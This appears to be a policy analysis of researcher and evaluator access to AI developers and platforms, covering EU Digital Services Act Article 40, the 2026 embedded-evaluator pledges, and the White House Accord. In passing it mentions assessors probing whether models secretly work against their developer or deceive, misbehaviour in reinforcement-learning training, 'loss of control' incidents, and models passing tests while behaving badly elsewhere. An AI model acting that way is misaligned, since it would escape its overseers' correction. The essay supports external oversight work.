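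Under all of these rules, someone else decides whether academics get access and what they look for. An older European law gives researchers their own right of access, but only to data from online platforms.

### Article 40, a legal right to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to very large platforms and search engines, those that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data, and study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections. The article gives them two routes:

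| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Non-public data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers can get | Large amounts of material that anyone can see on the site | Data from inside the company |
| Who decides on applications | The platform | A national regulator |
| In full effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |

The public route began badly at X, the social media platform, according to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), which draws on the Commission's decision against the company. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no set process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications, yet anyone could buy the same access for $5,000 a month. Three employees worked part-time on requests. X sometimes took more than a month to reply but gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions,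 and it often asked for details on one point and then rejected the application on another.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for its treatment of researchers. The decision also settled several disputes about eligibility. X could not reject researchers because they worked outside the EU or, for public data, because they had no institutional affiliation, and it could not steer them towards paid access. *Digital Services Act*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, adds that the Commission considers a delay of more than two months undue, and that eligible researchers may collect public data automatically without asking the platform first.

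Researchers can also sue for access to data. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International access to its data until the end of June, without quota limits, for research connected with Hungary's elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). The court confirmed that researchers can sue where they are based. The group had lost an earlier case over German elections because it had waited too long. German courts generally expect people to seek urgent orders within one or two months, so a group that spends that long answering a platform's questions may lose its chance.

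On 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's remedy plan. X promised free access to generous volumes of data, faster decisions, and terms of service that no longer forbid eligible researchers to collect public data. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, doubts that the change will last, and cites a tracker of applications in which X had not granted a single researcher direct access. The tracker relies on researchers sharing their correspondence, and those with a grievance may be more likely to share it. It also can't show how X behaves under the plan, because Samuel wrote only two weeks after the Commission accepted it.

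The route to non-public data is slower by design. A regulator assesses the application and sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform can ask for changes, which may lead to mediation, before the researchers get any data. Most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so most requests go through the Irish regulator. According to *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, the Irish regulator had not yet ordered a platform to hand over any data by June 2026. The guide also mentions a report that the regulator had rejected one application.

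Article 40 is therefore decent evidence that a legal right can eventually change a hostile company's behaviour, but that it does little until someone enforces it. Nearly three years passed between the start of the duty and an accepted plan, in a dispute about posts that anyone could read. A dispute about a model's activations would involve more secrets and harder technical questions.

AI companies may themselves soon become a test case for the article. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The label fits awkwardly because the law has no category for AI platforms, according to Bruns's notes on a conference talk (2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). Duties normally begin four months after designation, so they would start around December.

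Conversations with a chatbot are private, so the public route may give researchers very little. The non-public route could help someone studying, for example, how often ChatGPT misleads voters. Neither route is likely to let anyone examine the model's weights or a model that OpenAI has not released.

### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge that day and later spoke of "employee-like access".

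Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main technical reason for such access. Outsiders have mostly tested models shortly before release. The problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and such a test could not have caught it. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in the argument, but the attack did happen during OpenAI's own testing. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessments be continuous and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

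The companies and the evaluators then argued over who would control those reports. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although both had publicly promised evaluators independence. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its talks. It said that its previous evaluators control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major cuts.

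The companies also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. One idea discussed was to bar people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would be awkward because there are so few evaluators. METR, for example, is now working with both companies.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, which would remove one of the conflicts of interest described earlier.

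OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. Their work differs a good deal, and so do the limits on it:

| Assessor | What it will examine | A significant limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | It can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it separately |
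| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that the company's checks may have missed | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

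OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the embedded assessments as a pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. Transluce planned to start in early December and stay six weeks. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The new arrangements are a clear improvement, but none of the announced periods amounts to the continuous access that GovAI recommends.

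They also fall short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who complains that assessors can't read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators before the company fired him, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was retreating from.

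Some of these critics have reasons to dislike OpenAI. The company fired Korbak, and Mother Jones' publisher is suing it over copyright. But Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees with them on the central point. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. If Transluce requests further access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

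Transluce got some useful protections in return. It takes no payment from OpenAI apart from computing, equipment and workspace. It has editorial control of its report, subject to OpenAI's redactions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted version. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI can still withhold information from evaluators, but these clauses make it harder to do so unnoticed.

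Neither company's list includes a university. The pledges have brought in some academic safety researchers, if the term is broad enough to cover independent non-profits like METR, Transluce and SecureBio. But a professor with a good idea for a test still has no way to apply.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, covers more developers than the two pledges but commits them to less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it.

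The government and the companies set dates for it on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how they will put controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

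By early December the Accord had produced a timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators, but more than two weeks before signing they had pledged to admit them, so the Accord deserves little of the credit. The Accord will have achieved more if the other four hire auditors with real access by the end of the month.

### Obligation, agreement or the threat of a law

Supporters of a legal duty can point out that voluntary access is least reliable when outsiders most need it, because a company with a worrying model has the most to lose from a frank report and can shorten the visit or choose a different evaluator. OpenAI narrowed its own promise within about nine weeks, and Anthropic decided not to submit Mythos 5.1 to the British institute. Both decisions support this concern. X's record shows how a company may treat researchers when it doesn't want them. A law would also bind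 all developers at once.

The evidence that obligation produces results is weaker. Article 40 has led to a fine, court orders and promises, but so far to little completed research on non-public data. The Commission's powers over AI models are only four months old. The review of mandated collaboration discussed earlier found that whether compulsion works depends on the circumstances.

Supporters of voluntary agreements can point to their speed and the depth of access they allow. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access 33 days after its pledge, and none of the laws described above gives an independent researcher as much access. Willing partners can also revise their terms as they learn. Transluce and OpenAI already plan to do a broader assessment in early 2027, whereas a legislature might take years to amend a rule.

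A law might also fix requirements too early. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test. If legislators wrote today's tests into law, companies could pass them and claim official approval for models that behave badly in other settings. This is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but it doesn't do much to justify letting a company choose its testers or decide how long they stay.

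The record of voluntary participation is also very short, and both companies made their pledges under public scrutiny after embarrassing accidents. Nobody knows whether they would offer the same access after two years without accidents or public attention. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the pledges but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the evaluators' findings have little influence on decisions.

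A voluntary scheme backed by the threat of a law could combine some of the advantages of voluntary and compulsory schemes. Companies would design the access, knowing that a government would impose its own version if theirs was poor. Outside pressure worked in the Nevada tortoise dispute described earlier. X's plan of July 2026 may be another example, since Samuel suspects that the company offered it only to avoid daily penalties.

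The American evidence is harder to interpret. OpenAI said that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord. It announced them in the same week that California sued it over 80 alleged incidents of "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, which goes further than OpenAI's own statement. But the original pledge came two months before the lawsuit, and negotiations with four organisations must have started before the week of the announcement.

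A threat to regulate works only if companies believe it. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that at the signing of the Accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the White House as considering whether to make the commitments binding. A developer that heard both messages could reasonably decide to wait. The EU and individual states make more believable threats because they already have laws they can enforce or tighten.

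Whether to oblige developers to take part also depends on what they would have to do. A legal duty to disclose is practical, and the case for a legal minimum of outside testing is fairly strong, because a regulator can check dates, versions and access without having to judge how willingly a developer cooperates. Developers and evaluators could then agree on deeper access, as METR and Anthropic have done. Joint research should stay voluntary because an unwilling partner contributes little.

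Even a strict duty to hire an auditor might not help university researchers, since a developer could comply by hiring a consulting firm. To bring them in, a law would need a provision closer to Article 40, under which researchers propose the question and a regulator decides whether they qualify. It would also need a deadline for the company's reply, and a regulator with enough staff to check that companies meet it.
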